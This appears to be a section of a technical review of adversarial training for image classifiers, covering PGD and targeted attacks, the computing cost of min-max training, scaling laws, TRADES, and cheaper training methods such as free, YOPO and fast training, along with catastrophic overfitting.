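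For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. But the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the allowed box, and the angles between them were near 90 degrees. Along a straight line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. PGD was therefore finding many separate maxima of about the same height. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so FGSM could not have found them.

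From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, will find much higher maxima than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack. The idea resembles an assumption in cryptography, where a code needs to resist only attackers with realistic computing power. The argument was important in 2017, after earlier work had used only a linear approximation.

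The clustering is good evidence about what PGD usually finds, but weak evidence about the highest maximum. Suppose PGD reaches a much higher maximum only from a fraction p of the allowed box. The chance that 100,000 random starts all miss that region is about e^(−100,000p). At 95% confidence, an experiment with no outliers therefore rules out only regions that fill more than 0.003% of the box.

In high dimensions, a region can be much smaller than that even if it spans nearly the whole allowed interval in every coordinate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a region that covers 99% of the interval for each one fills only 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, of the box. Random starts would almost never land in it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist, and argue that first-order methods would struggle to find them. That is a reasonable claim about attackers who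 use such methods, but it does not limit the true worst case.

The MNIST results also show that small differences in loss can decide whether an attack succeeds. With 100 steps, increasing the number of starting points from one to 20 reduced robust accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%. So on about 2.5% of the images, at least one of the added starting points led to an error when the single one did not.

Proofs that PGD comes close to the best attack exist only for very restricted networks. Mianjy and Arora proved one for a network with a single hidden layer and two classes, against an ℓ2 budget. The hidden units are leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative totals instead of replacing them with zero. Let p* be the probability that the network gives to the wrong class under the best possible attack, and p the same probability under the best change PGD passes through. After T steps of a small enough size η,

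p* ≤ 2p + 4ε²/(ηT).

As T grows, the last term vanishes, and PGD achieves at least half of p*. This doesn't guarantee an error, because p* is at most 1 and an error requires p to exceed one half. But a stronger intermediate inequality in the proof implies that PGD will cause an error after enough steps if p* is above about 0.85.

The theorem also assumes that the best attack causes an error by a certain margin, which grows with the budget. Mianjy and Arora explain that PGD only gets close to the best attack in any finite time, so if that attack barely succeeds, PGD can take arbitrarily long to find one that works. Nobody has a comparable proof for real image classifiers, which have many layers and many classes.

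### Which loss the attacker should climb

The proof also needed a different loss. With two classes and a margin m, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Mianjy and Arora's attacker maximises a reflected version, −ln(1 + e^m). Both losses rise as the margin falls, so the same perturbation maximises both. But when the network is right with a margin of 10, the slope of cross-entropy is about −0.00005, while that of the reflected loss is almost −1. An attacker whose steps are proportional to the cross-entropy gradient will therefore barely move from such an image.

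On an ordinary network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, an ℓ2 attack of this kind caused an error rate of 0.3% with cross-entropy and 25.6% with the reflected loss. An iterative attack with signed steps caused an error rate of 28.6% with either loss, because taking the sign discards the size of the gradient. The reflected loss also made little difference when Mianjy and Arora used it to train networks on CIFAR-10.

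With three or more classes, an attack can find the true maximum of the cross-entropy and still miss a change that makes the network err. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows this by comparing two possible outputs. Suppose there are ten classes and one allowed change leaves the true class with a probability of 0.11 and every other class with 0.10 or less. The network still classifies the input correctly, although the loss is 2.21. Another change gives the true class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, which causes an error with a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first change and reports that the attack failed.

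The same thing can happen in a three-class linear classifier. Robey and colleagues use one with scores (−x₂, −x₁, x₁), an input of (0, −1) and an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The first class is the true one, and the original scores are (1, 0, 0). The change that maximises cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), which lowers the true score to 0.2 and leaves both wrong scores at 0. The loss is 0.97, and the prediction is still correct. The change (0.57, 0.57) gives a lower loss of 0.92, but the scores become about (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the classifier wrongly predicts the third class. This happens because cross-entropy depends on the combined weight of all the wrong classes, while an error requires only one of them to score higher than the true class.

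Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class j, let

Mⱼ(δ) = (score of class j) − (score of the true class)

on the image x + δ. If some allowed δ makes some Mⱼ positive, that δ causes an error. If none does, no change within the budget can make the classifier prefer a wrong class. Maximising the largest Mⱼ is therefore equivalent to searching for an error, and unlike the error itself, each Mⱼ has a useful gradient. Their attack, called BETA (for "best targeted attack"), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the change with the largest Mⱼ.

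The equivalence assumes that each search finds the true maximum. For a deep network, these searches face the same difficulties as PGD, so a failed BETA attack does not prove that the image is safe.

BETA needs one search for every wrong class, which means nine on CIFAR-10 and 999 on a dataset with a thousand classes. Targeting only the most likely wrong class would take less computation, but Mianjy and Arora give an example where this fails. A linear classifier has scores (2x₁, x₁, 10x₂), the input is (1, 0) and the attacker may move it a distance of 0.3. The second class has the highest score of the wrong classes, 1 against 2 for the true class, but no allowed change can make it win because its score stays at half the true class's. The third class starts at 0 but reaches 3 if x₂ rises by 0.3, while the true class stays at 2.

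In tests on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks then available, BETA's estimates of robust accuracy differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 to 0.17 points. BETA used 30 steps per class and one start, and ran about five times faster than AutoAttack on average. An existing targeted version of APGD, also limited to 30 steps and one start, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine networks. The results therefore support attacking wrong classes one at a time more than they support BETA itself.

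During training, the developer still minimises cross-entropy on the examples that BETA finds. The attacker and developer therefore optimise different quantities, and one's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss, which is why Robey and colleagues call the game non-zero-sum. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 this way with 10 steps per class and compared them with networks trained on 10-step PGD. At the best checkpoint of each run, robust accuracy under APGD was 44.3% for BETA training and 44.4% for PGD training. By the end of training, it was 44.1% for BETA and 42.6% for PGD. BETA training had mostly avoided robust overfitting, a decline in robust accuracy on test images late in training. For a developer who saves the best checkpoint, BETA training requires about nine times as many attack gradients and adds little robustness, although clean accuracy at that checkpoint was higher, at 85.4%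 against 83.7%.

The robust error is still at most ρ(θ)/ln 2 when ρ(θ) is the true worst-case cross-entropy, so Robey and colleagues go too far in claiming that using cross-entropy for both the attack and the training "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". Their objection does apply to the single example that an attack returns, which the network may classify correctly despite a high loss. It also suggests a better bound. If the attacker could maximise the margins exactly, the robust error would be at most the average cross-entropy on the resulting examples divided by ln 2, and this average never exceeds ρ(θ).

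### Stronger attacks for the same computing budget

Targeted attacks are effective, but they need more computation as the number of classes grows. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried to get most of the benefit from a single search. They built on a loss called DLR (difference of logits ratio), which subtracts the true class's score from the highest wrong-class score, then divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all the scores by ten therefore leaves DLR unchanged, although it can shrink the gradient of cross-entropy almost to zero.

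Their attack uses cross-entropy for APGD's initial gradient and DLR for the main search. The stronger version adds a few steps at the start of the main search that push the image away from its tenth most likely class. These are the results at a budget of 8/255 on networks of the same design, with 100 steps and one start:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy only | 70.28% | 272 s | 44.06% | 213 s |
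| APGD, DLR only | 68.23% | 276 s | 39.59% | 216 s |
| Al-Najjar and Jelasity's stronger version | 67.44% | 275 s | 38.94% | 215 s |
| APGD, targeted | 67.29% | 1,938 s | 38.81% | 1,241 s |

Most of the improvement over cross-entropy came from switching to DLR, and the mixed attack closed most of the remaining gap to the targeted one with about a seventh of the computation on CIFAR-10. Reversing the order of the two losses was much less effective, with 69.55% on CIFAR-10. Al-Najjar and Jelasity chose the tenth class without tuning and offer no theory for why pushing away from it helps.

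These measurements also qualify the first-order conjecture. All four attacks use only gradients, yet on CIFAR-100 the one that maximizes cross-entropy overestimates robust accuracy by at least five points. Mądry and colleagues' experiment could not have revealed this, because all its searches maximized the same loss. The conjecture may still be right about how high cross-entropy can go, but withstanding PGD on cross-entropy doesn't mean that a network withstands other first-order attacks. The size of the gap depends on the network. On Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network, 30 steps on a loss proposed by Carlini and Wagner left 46.8% of images correctly classified, slightly more than the 45.8% left by 20 steps on cross-entropy.

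Hou, Gao and Liu (2026), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, look for ways to reduce the computation within each step. A PGD step runs the image forward through every layer and then runs the gradient back, so an attack with 20 to 100 steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as one prediction. Attackers with limited computing power usually take fewer steps. But Hou and colleagues found that in a network trained on CIFAR-10, the values inside the layers hardly change from one step to the next after the first few steps. The changes were even smaller in an adversarially trained network, and they shrank at different rates in different layers.

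Much of the later computation is therefore redundant, and the attacker could reuse a layer's old values and run extra steps with the computation saved. Hou and colleagues treat each layer at each step as a choice between recomputing its values and reusing them. Stopping early is the special case in which the attacker recomputes every layer up to some step and none afterwards, so the best schedule of this kind is at least as strong as the best early stop that uses the same amount of computation.

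The best schedule is hard to find. An attack with 20 steps on an 18-layer network has 2^360 possible schedules, and evaluating each one requires running the attack. Reused values also interrupt the chain of derivatives that backpropagation needs. Hou and colleagues select the computations with a rule they call spiking forward computation and use a substitute gradient for the backward pass. Their guarantee covers the best schedule but not necessarily the one this rule selects, so experiments are needed to show that the rule does better than stopping early.

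## What the training costs and what more computing power buys

Min-max training attacks each training image before using it to update the weights, so most of the computation goes into the attacks. Robust networks also tend to need more weights than ordinary ones, which increases the computation per attack, and more training images, which increases the number of attacks.

### Counting the passes

In ordinary training, each batch of images needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Min-max training with K attack steps needs K + 1 of each, K to find the perturbations and one to update the weights. By this count, Mądry and colleagues needed 8 times as many passes as ordinary training for CIFAR-10, where K was 7, and 41 times as many for MNIST, where K was 40.

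The count is too high because an attack step needs only part of the backward pass. A full backward pass carries the gradient back through the values in each layer and also computes a gradient for every weight. An attack step can skip the weight gradients, since the weights stay fixed during the attack. If the forward pass and each part of the backward pass take one unit of computation, an ordinary update takes 3 units and an attack step takes 2. A min-max update with K attack steps then takes 2K + 3 units, or (2K + 3)/3 times as much computation as an ordinary update.

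| Attack steps K | Passes, K + 1 | Computation, (2K + 3)/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.7 |
| 40 | 41 | 27.7 |

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) checked this kind of estimate by counting the arithmetic operations in its own training program. With 10 attack steps, one update took as much arithmetic as 27 forward passes, or 9 times an ordinary update. The attack accounted for 20 of the 27. The other 7 exceed the formula's 3 because the training loss, TRADES, uses both the original and the altered image. Published multiples for 10 steps therefore vary with what the program computes. The "around 10×" from Hou and colleagues is close to the simple pass count.

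Running times show a similar pattern. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with many different methods, mainly to compare faster substitutes for PGD. PGD training took 6,954 seconds, 3.5 times as long as the 1,996 seconds for one-step FGSM training. The formula predicts a ratio of 3.4 if PGD takes 7 steps and 4.6 if it takes 10. Pan and Yao don't give the number of steps, and they didn't time ordinary training. If FGSM training takes 1.7 times as long as ordinary training, as the formula predicts, then ordinary training would have taken about 20 minutes and PGD training almost six times as long.

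Peak memory hardly differed, at 1.30 GB for PGD and 1.39 GB for FGSM, because the program can discard the values from one attack step before it starts the next. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images in 200 classes, PGD training took nearly eight hours, again about 3.5 times as long as FGSM training.

### Steps that have to wait for each other

Each attack step starts from the image that the previous step produced, so the steps for one image can't run at the same time. A developer with more processors can attack more images at once, but each update still has to wait for K attack steps in a row, and extra processors don't shorten that wait much. They also make the saving in the formula less useful, because a processor with spare capacity could compute the weight gradients alongside the rest of the backward pass. Skipping those gradients then saves little time, and each update takes closer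 to K + 1 times as long as an ordinary one.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first use of PGD training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. The developers split each batch across 50 machines, with 32 images on each, and kept 3 more machines as backups. With 1,600 images per batch, each pass through the data took fewer updates, so the machines had to wait for one another less often.

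### Larger networks

A fairly simple boundary can be enough to separate the training images by class. A robust network must also keep the whole box of allowed changes around each image on the correct side of the boundary, and a straight line that separates two sets of points may cut through the boxes around them. Mądry and colleagues argued that robust classification therefore takes more capacity, meaning a network able to represent more complicated functions.

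"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested the effect of network size on MNIST, starting with a convolutional network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units after that, then repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits in ordinary training, but under PGD training they assigned every image to the same class. As the networks grew, the loss on the adversarial training examples fell. On CIFAR-10, the paper compared a standard residual network with a version ten times as wide. Widening also made ordinary networks somewhat more resistant to one-step attacks and made attacks transfer less well between networks.

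Making a network ten times as wide gives it roughly a hundred times as many weights, because the number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to the number of filters in that layer times the number in the layer before. Each of the K + 1 passes then needs about a hundred times as much arithmetic.

Later research supports the link between size and robustness. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites separate studies in which greater depth, greater width and more unlabelled training data each made image classifiers more robust. But *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that robustness grew much less than proportionally with model size, and it urges researchers to look beyond adding computing power.

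### More images

Robust classification can also require more training data than standard classification. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple problem in which each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions. They showed that a single training example can be enough for high clean accuracy, while the number needed for robust accuracy grows at least as fast as √d/log d. Real images aren't distributed this way, so the result doesn't give a number for CIFAR-10.

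*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) has entries on RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests submitted networks with AutoAttack at a fixed perturbation budget. The entries include the same architecture trained with and without extra images from outside CIFAR-10. The extra images raised robust accuracy from 57.1% to 65.9%, and clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1%. Among the paper's entries with extra images, using a network with seven times as many weights raised robust accuracy by only 3.1 points.

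CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so developers now generate more with diffusion models, which learn to produce images like those in a given collection. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images for their best network. Another network they trained only on generated images reached 71.7% robust accuracy, higher than any earlier network.

Pan and Yao warn that so many generated images may blur the line between training and test data, so scores may overstate robustness on new pictures. For this reason, they banned outside and generated images from their benchmark. The worry is plausible, because a generator that imitates CIFAR-10 closely will produce pictures close to some of the dataset's test images. Part of the gains may therefore not carry over to pictures from another source, though this doesn't mean the gains are false.

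### The loss of clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' wide network misclassified 4.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 12.7% after min-max training. That is a considerable loss of accuracy for an operator whose system attackers rarely target. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) therefore recommends adversarial training mainly for models with security applications.

Some of this loss may be unavoidable. Suppose one strong feature matches the label 90% of the time and the attacker can't change it. Many weak features together identify the label 99% of the time, but the attacker can make them look like those of the other class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has to rely on the weak features when they disagree with the strong one, so the attacker can fool it on almost every image. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 90% with or without an attack. No training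 method can produce a classifier that is both robust and 99% accurate on clean images, because that accuracy depends on features the attacker can change.

People recognise most slightly altered images, which suggests that real pictures contain better strong features than this example does. Some of the loss may therefore come from how developers train networks. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined training images so close to a class boundary that a perturbation of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, could cause an error. Training with much smaller perturbations on these images, or none at all, barely changed robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation raised clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on all the other images badly damaged robustness.

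Wang, Ye and colleagues conclude that full-size perturbations near the boundary make the boundary more complex without making the network more robust. Their experiment used one small network on CIFAR-10, but this early evidence suggests that some of the clean accuracy lost in ordinary min-max training is lost without any gain in robustness.

### TRADES, a dial between the two accuracies

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, a training loss that lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. For one image, it is

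L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)),

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities for the original image and p(x + δ) the list for the altered one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two such lists are. It is the sum over the classes of p(x) times ln(p(x)/p(x + δ)), and it is zero when the lists agree. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises answers that an allowed change can move, whether or not they are right. The attacker accordingly looks for the change that moves the prediction furthest from the clean one, where ordinary PGD training looks for the highest loss on the true label.

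Suppose two networks classify an image that has two possible classes. Network A gives the true class a probability of 0.95, but the attacker can lower this to 0.45, which causes an error. Network B gives the true class a probability of only 0.60, but the attacker can't get it below 0.55. The first term is 0.05 for A and 0.51 for B, while the divergence is 0.59 for A and 0.005 for B. With β = 0.5, the totals are 0.35 for A and 0.51 for B, so training favours A. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the totals are 3.00 for A and 0.54 for B, so training favours B.

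At β = 0, TRADES is ordinary training. If β is very large, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to give nearly the same answer to every image, since an attacker can't change a constant prediction. The developer has to find a useful value in between by trial and error.

RobustBench lists TRADES and Mądry and colleagues' method on networks of the same architecture. TRADES has 84.9% clean accuracy and 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.1% and 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' method, so its clean accuracy is 2.2 points lower and its robust accuracy 9.1 points higher. The loss function may not explain all of the difference. The developers trained the networks at different times with different settings, and robust overfitting makes the result of PGD training depend heavily on when it stops.

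Pan and Yao also report that averaging the network's weights over the course of training raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5%, while clean accuracy fell by 3 points and running time rose by about 1%. Such a large improvement from so little extra computation is a reason to be careful about crediting leaderboard gains to scale.

### The best results so far

In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was still Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 2024, with 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The table shows how the record developed and includes *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), whose largest network held the record for a time. Each network's name gives its depth in layers and its width relative to a standard network, and the number of weights follows from the layer sizes.

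| Entry | Network | Weights | Added images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | None | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | Outside images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
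| *Better Diffusion Models* | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, smaller | WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 300 million generated | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, larger | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Clean accuracy has recovered along with robustness, and the best robust network is now about one point behind the ordinary one in the table. The comparison favors the robust network, because the ordinary one is much smaller and was trained without added images. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the best ordinary classifiers reach close to 100% clean accuracy.

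A later method, MeanSparse, modified Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network and seemed to beat the record, with 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. A version of the attack adapted to the modification lowered this to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's score. The other scores in the table are also upper bounds, since a stronger attack could lower them.

CIFAR-10 is an easy dataset, and robust accuracy is much lower on harder ones. The best CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench reaches 42.7%, with 50 million generated images and the same architecture that reached 70.7% on CIFAR-10. Without added images, Pan and Yao's PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5% on CIFAR-10, 26.9% on CIFAR-100 and 19.8% on Tiny-ImageNet.

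Researchers know less about adversarial training on larger images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein noted that most studies had used small images and one family of networks, and they developed a training scheme for ImageNet that works across several modern architectures. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies the repeated attack on every image as the main obstacle to larger training runs. It also cites the gains from 50 million added images on CIFAR-10 and from larger networks on ImageNet as signs that scaling up could be worthwhile.

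### How far scaling could go

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict the return on further scaling. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on between 5 and 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. For generated images as good as real ones, one formula is

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, a and b are constants estimated from the experiments. Larger networks reduce the first term and more images reduce the second. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

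The computation needed grows with the product of N and D. In the setting studied, it was about 7,822 × N × D operations, so training a network with 100 million weights on 100 million images takes about 8 × 10^19. According to the formulas, the best way to use more computation is to increase N and D at about the same rate when the images are good. The previous record came from a network that was too large and trained on too few images. With the same training computation, the 79-million-weight network in the table beat that 267-million-weight network by about a point, and it also needs less computation to run.

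Using the same formulas, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people, at about 90% robust accuracy, would take roughly 10^30 operations, about a billion times as many as the best network, which took over 10^21. That would occupy 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024 for some 3,000 years. The estimate extrapolates by nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks on one dataset and assumes an unlimited supply of perfect images, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor. But even if it is a thousand times too high, matching people would take a million times the computation of the current record, so their conclusion that progress needs better algorithms and architectures looks safe.

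A developer could also use the computation when running the model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports large gains in robustness from this in models that process both images and text, provided that training has prepared the model to benefit. Its experiments mostly used small models. It also cites work in which extra computation increased the risk, because attackers could see the model's reasoning or the model acted on its own.

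### Why the limit is below 100%

Bartoldson and colleagues' fitted loss never reaches zero, and their predicted accuracy levels off near 90%. They suspected that some of the altered images no longer match their labels, so three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the best network. The three were right on about 64% of these images, on average, and did about 25 percentage points better on the unaltered versions. If people also correctly classified every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.5%.

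Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because at most one of the four classifiers named the labelled class and no person did so with high confidence. For 39% of these images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Some clearly show an animal from a class other than the labelled one. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

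The two figures of about 90% measure different things, so their agreement is only suggestive. The formula predicts how a future network would do against attacks on that network. The people looked at images designed to fool a different classifier, and an attack aimed at people might have fooled them more often. Three participants, all from the research team, are also too few for a precise figure.

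The invalid images matter whatever the exact limit is. The min-max objective keeps the original label for every change within the budget, but a budget of 8/255 is enough to make that label wrong for some CIFAR-10 images. On those images, training teaches the network to give an answer that a careful person would reject, and the benchmark counts any other answer as an error. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that training attacks produce such images, and they recommend limiting attacks to changes that leave the original label correct.

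## Cheaper attacks during training and how they fail

The attacks take most of the computation in min-max training, so developers have tried to reduce it. Some reuse the backward pass that updates the weights, some run most attack steps through a single layer, some take only one step, and some leave the attack out of the early part of training. All of these methods train the weights on a poorer approximation of the worst change to the input. This usually reduces robustness slightly, but with one-step attacks the network can lose all its robustness within a single pass through the data.

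### Free training

The backward pass for a weight update carries the gradient of the loss back to the first layer. Carrying it on to the pixels also gives the input gradient, for very little extra computation. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use that gradient for the attack. Their method trains on each batch m times in a row. Each time, the developer does three things:

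1. Run the images, with their current perturbation δ, forward and backward once to get both gradients.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Add ε times the sign of the input gradient to δ, and clip every entry to between −ε and ε.

One backward pass gives only one attack step, so the developer repeats each batch m times to build up a multi-step attack. The developer also divides the number of passes through the data by m, which keeps the total number of updates the same, so the attack adds almost no computation. Each new batch starts with the perturbation left over from the last one, even though the images are different.

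The attack is always one update behind, because the input gradient is computed before the weights are updated. The network is also updated m times in a row on the same few images. Shafahi and colleagues tested this repetition without any attack and found that clean accuracy fell slightly for small m and drastically for large m.

With m = 8, free training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD training with 7 steps. Its robust accuracy was about a percentage point higher than PGD training's. Free training also produced a robust ImageNet classifier in two days on one workstation with four processors, whereas earlier projects had used 53 and 128 processors.

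### YOPO

By the chain rule, the input gradient is the product of two factors, which describe how the loss responds to the first layer's output and how that output responds to the pixels. Computing the first factor, p, takes a pass through the whole network, while the second requires only the first layer. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, not the group that introduced TRADES) therefore reuses each value of p for several attack steps. Its method, YOPO-m-n, computes p in m full passes and takes n steps with each value, so YOPO-5-3 takes 15 attack steps with only 5 full passes. The method also adds up the weight gradients from all the full passes, so the intermediate perturbations contribute to training.

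Zhang and colleagues derive the method from control theory, where the conditions for an optimal perturbation involve only the first layer's weights once p is given. But p changes with the perturbation, so keeping it fixed is an approximation. If the first layer is a plain convolution with no ReLU, the second factor is constant as well. The n steps then all go in the same direction and add up to one longer step, so YOPO-5-3 with steps of 2/255 is much like PGD with five steps of 6/255.

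On a 34-layer wide network, YOPO-5-3 achieved slightly higher robust accuracy than 10-step PGD training in less than a fifth of the time. YOPO-3-5 took only 299 minutes, but its robust accuracy was 43.0%. Free training is nearly the same as YOPO with n = 1, except that YOPO updates the weights only at the end of the batch. Shafahi and colleagues reached 48.03% with the same network size and batch size, compared with 47.98% for YOPO-5-3.

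### Fast training

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) noticed that the leftover perturbation in free training has little to do with the new images. They guessed that it helps simply because the attack starts from a nonzero perturbation. Their method draws a random δ within the budget, takes a single FGSM step of size 1.25ε, and clips the result. Each update needs two forward and backward passes, compared with one in free training.

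They also borrowed techniques from a competition for fast ordinary training, including half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run. Their network reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in 6 minutes, while Mądry and colleagues' program took about 83 hours on the same kind of processor. With the same techniques and network, 7-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. The single-step attack therefore made training about 2.8 times faster, while the other changes, including a smaller network, made it nearly 300 times faster.

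The table gives the published CIFAR-10 results. The times are comparable only within each paper. Wong and colleagues tested with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts, and the other two groups used 20 steps.

| Figures from | Training | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |
| | Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps | 87.3% | 47.0% | 2,713 |
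| | Free, m = 8 | 86.3% | 47.0% | 667 |
| | YOPO-5-3 | 86.7% | 48.0% | 476 |
| Wong and colleagues | PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |
| | Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| | Fast | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |

In Wong and colleagues' own comparison, fast training is 4.6 points behind PGD training, although they claim it is as effective. It matched free training on ImageNet at 2/255, reaching 43.4% in 12 hours, while free training reached 43.3% in 52 hours. They also trained small networks on MNIST and used integer programming to calculate the exact share of test images that the networks classify correctly under every change of up to 0.1. This share was 96.8% for fast training and 96.7% for PGD training, so one-step training can produce real robustness, at least at a small budget.

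### Adding the attack later

The weights change quickly early in training, so a carefully computed worst change to an input soon goes out of date. In 2020 Gupta, Dube and Verma proposed starting with ordinary training and switching to PGD training later. They reported that this made training up to 2.5 times faster without loss of accuracy. With 7 attack steps, saving this much time requires ordinary training for roughly 70% of the updates.

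A related scheme trains on FGSM examples first and on PGD examples later, on the theory that the inner maximisation needs more accuracy towards the end of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that in the worst case it takes as much computation as PGD training. How much computation such schemes save depends on how late the developer can switch to PGD.

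### Catastrophic overfitting

When Wong and colleagues started the FGSM step from zero, the final network classified 85.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but had 0.0% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. The same failure, which they called catastrophic overfitting, occurred with a random start and a step of 2ε. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, accuracy under PGD collapses on the training images too, because the network has overfitted to the attack used in training rather than to those images.

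Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a collapse in an 18-layer network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For the first 20 or so passes through the data, the average loss under PGD stayed at most 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around the 23rd pass, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

The weight update uses the loss at only one altered version of each image, the point where the FGSM step lands. A collapse can develop from this in the following way:

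1. At first, the loss is close to linear across the allowed changes. FGSM lands near the worst change, and lowering the loss there lowers it elsewhere too.
2. The weight updates bend the loss, so that it rises from the original image, peaks partway along the step and falls again before the end.
3. FGSM uses only the slope at its starting point, so it still takes the full step and lands beyond the peak. The training example is now easier than the worst one.
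4. Further updates reduce the loss at the landing point. No training example lies near the peak, so nothing stops the peak from growing.
5. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the peak, where the network makes an error.

Suppose the loss after a fraction s of the FGSM step is 0.1 + 8s(1 − s). The slope at the start is 8, so the linear approximation predicts a loss of 8.1 at the end of the step. The actual loss there is 0.1, and the network gives the true class a probability of 0.90. Halfway along the step, the loss is 2.1 and the probability is only 0.12. Training uses the loss at the end of the step, even though a perturbation half the maximum allowed size does far more damage.

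Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, measured this shape by applying FGSM with other step sizes to a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, so a smaller change fooled the network more often than a larger one. During a collapse, some perturbed training examples have a lower loss than the original images, which explains how accuracy under FGSM can rise above clean accuracy. Wong and colleagues likewise found that PGD attacks tend to end inside the allowed box on a collapsed network but near its edge on a robust one.

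This is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. A developer who tested only with FGSM would have seen robust accuracy double during the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so it doesn't require a deep network.

### Why a random start helps

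Wong and colleagues attribute the success of the random start to the variety it adds to the perturbations. From a zero start, FGSM moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε, so the network may become robust only to changes of that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by training with a version of PGD that moves every entry of the final perturbation to −ε or ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety is unnecessary when the attack takes several steps. Free training is further evidence, because its full-size steps from zero produce only the values −ε, 0 and ε.

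Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start works by making the perturbation smaller. Some pixels start on the far side of their interval, and a single step doesn't take them all the way to the opposite edge. For a step size α of up to 2ε, the mean squared change per pixel is

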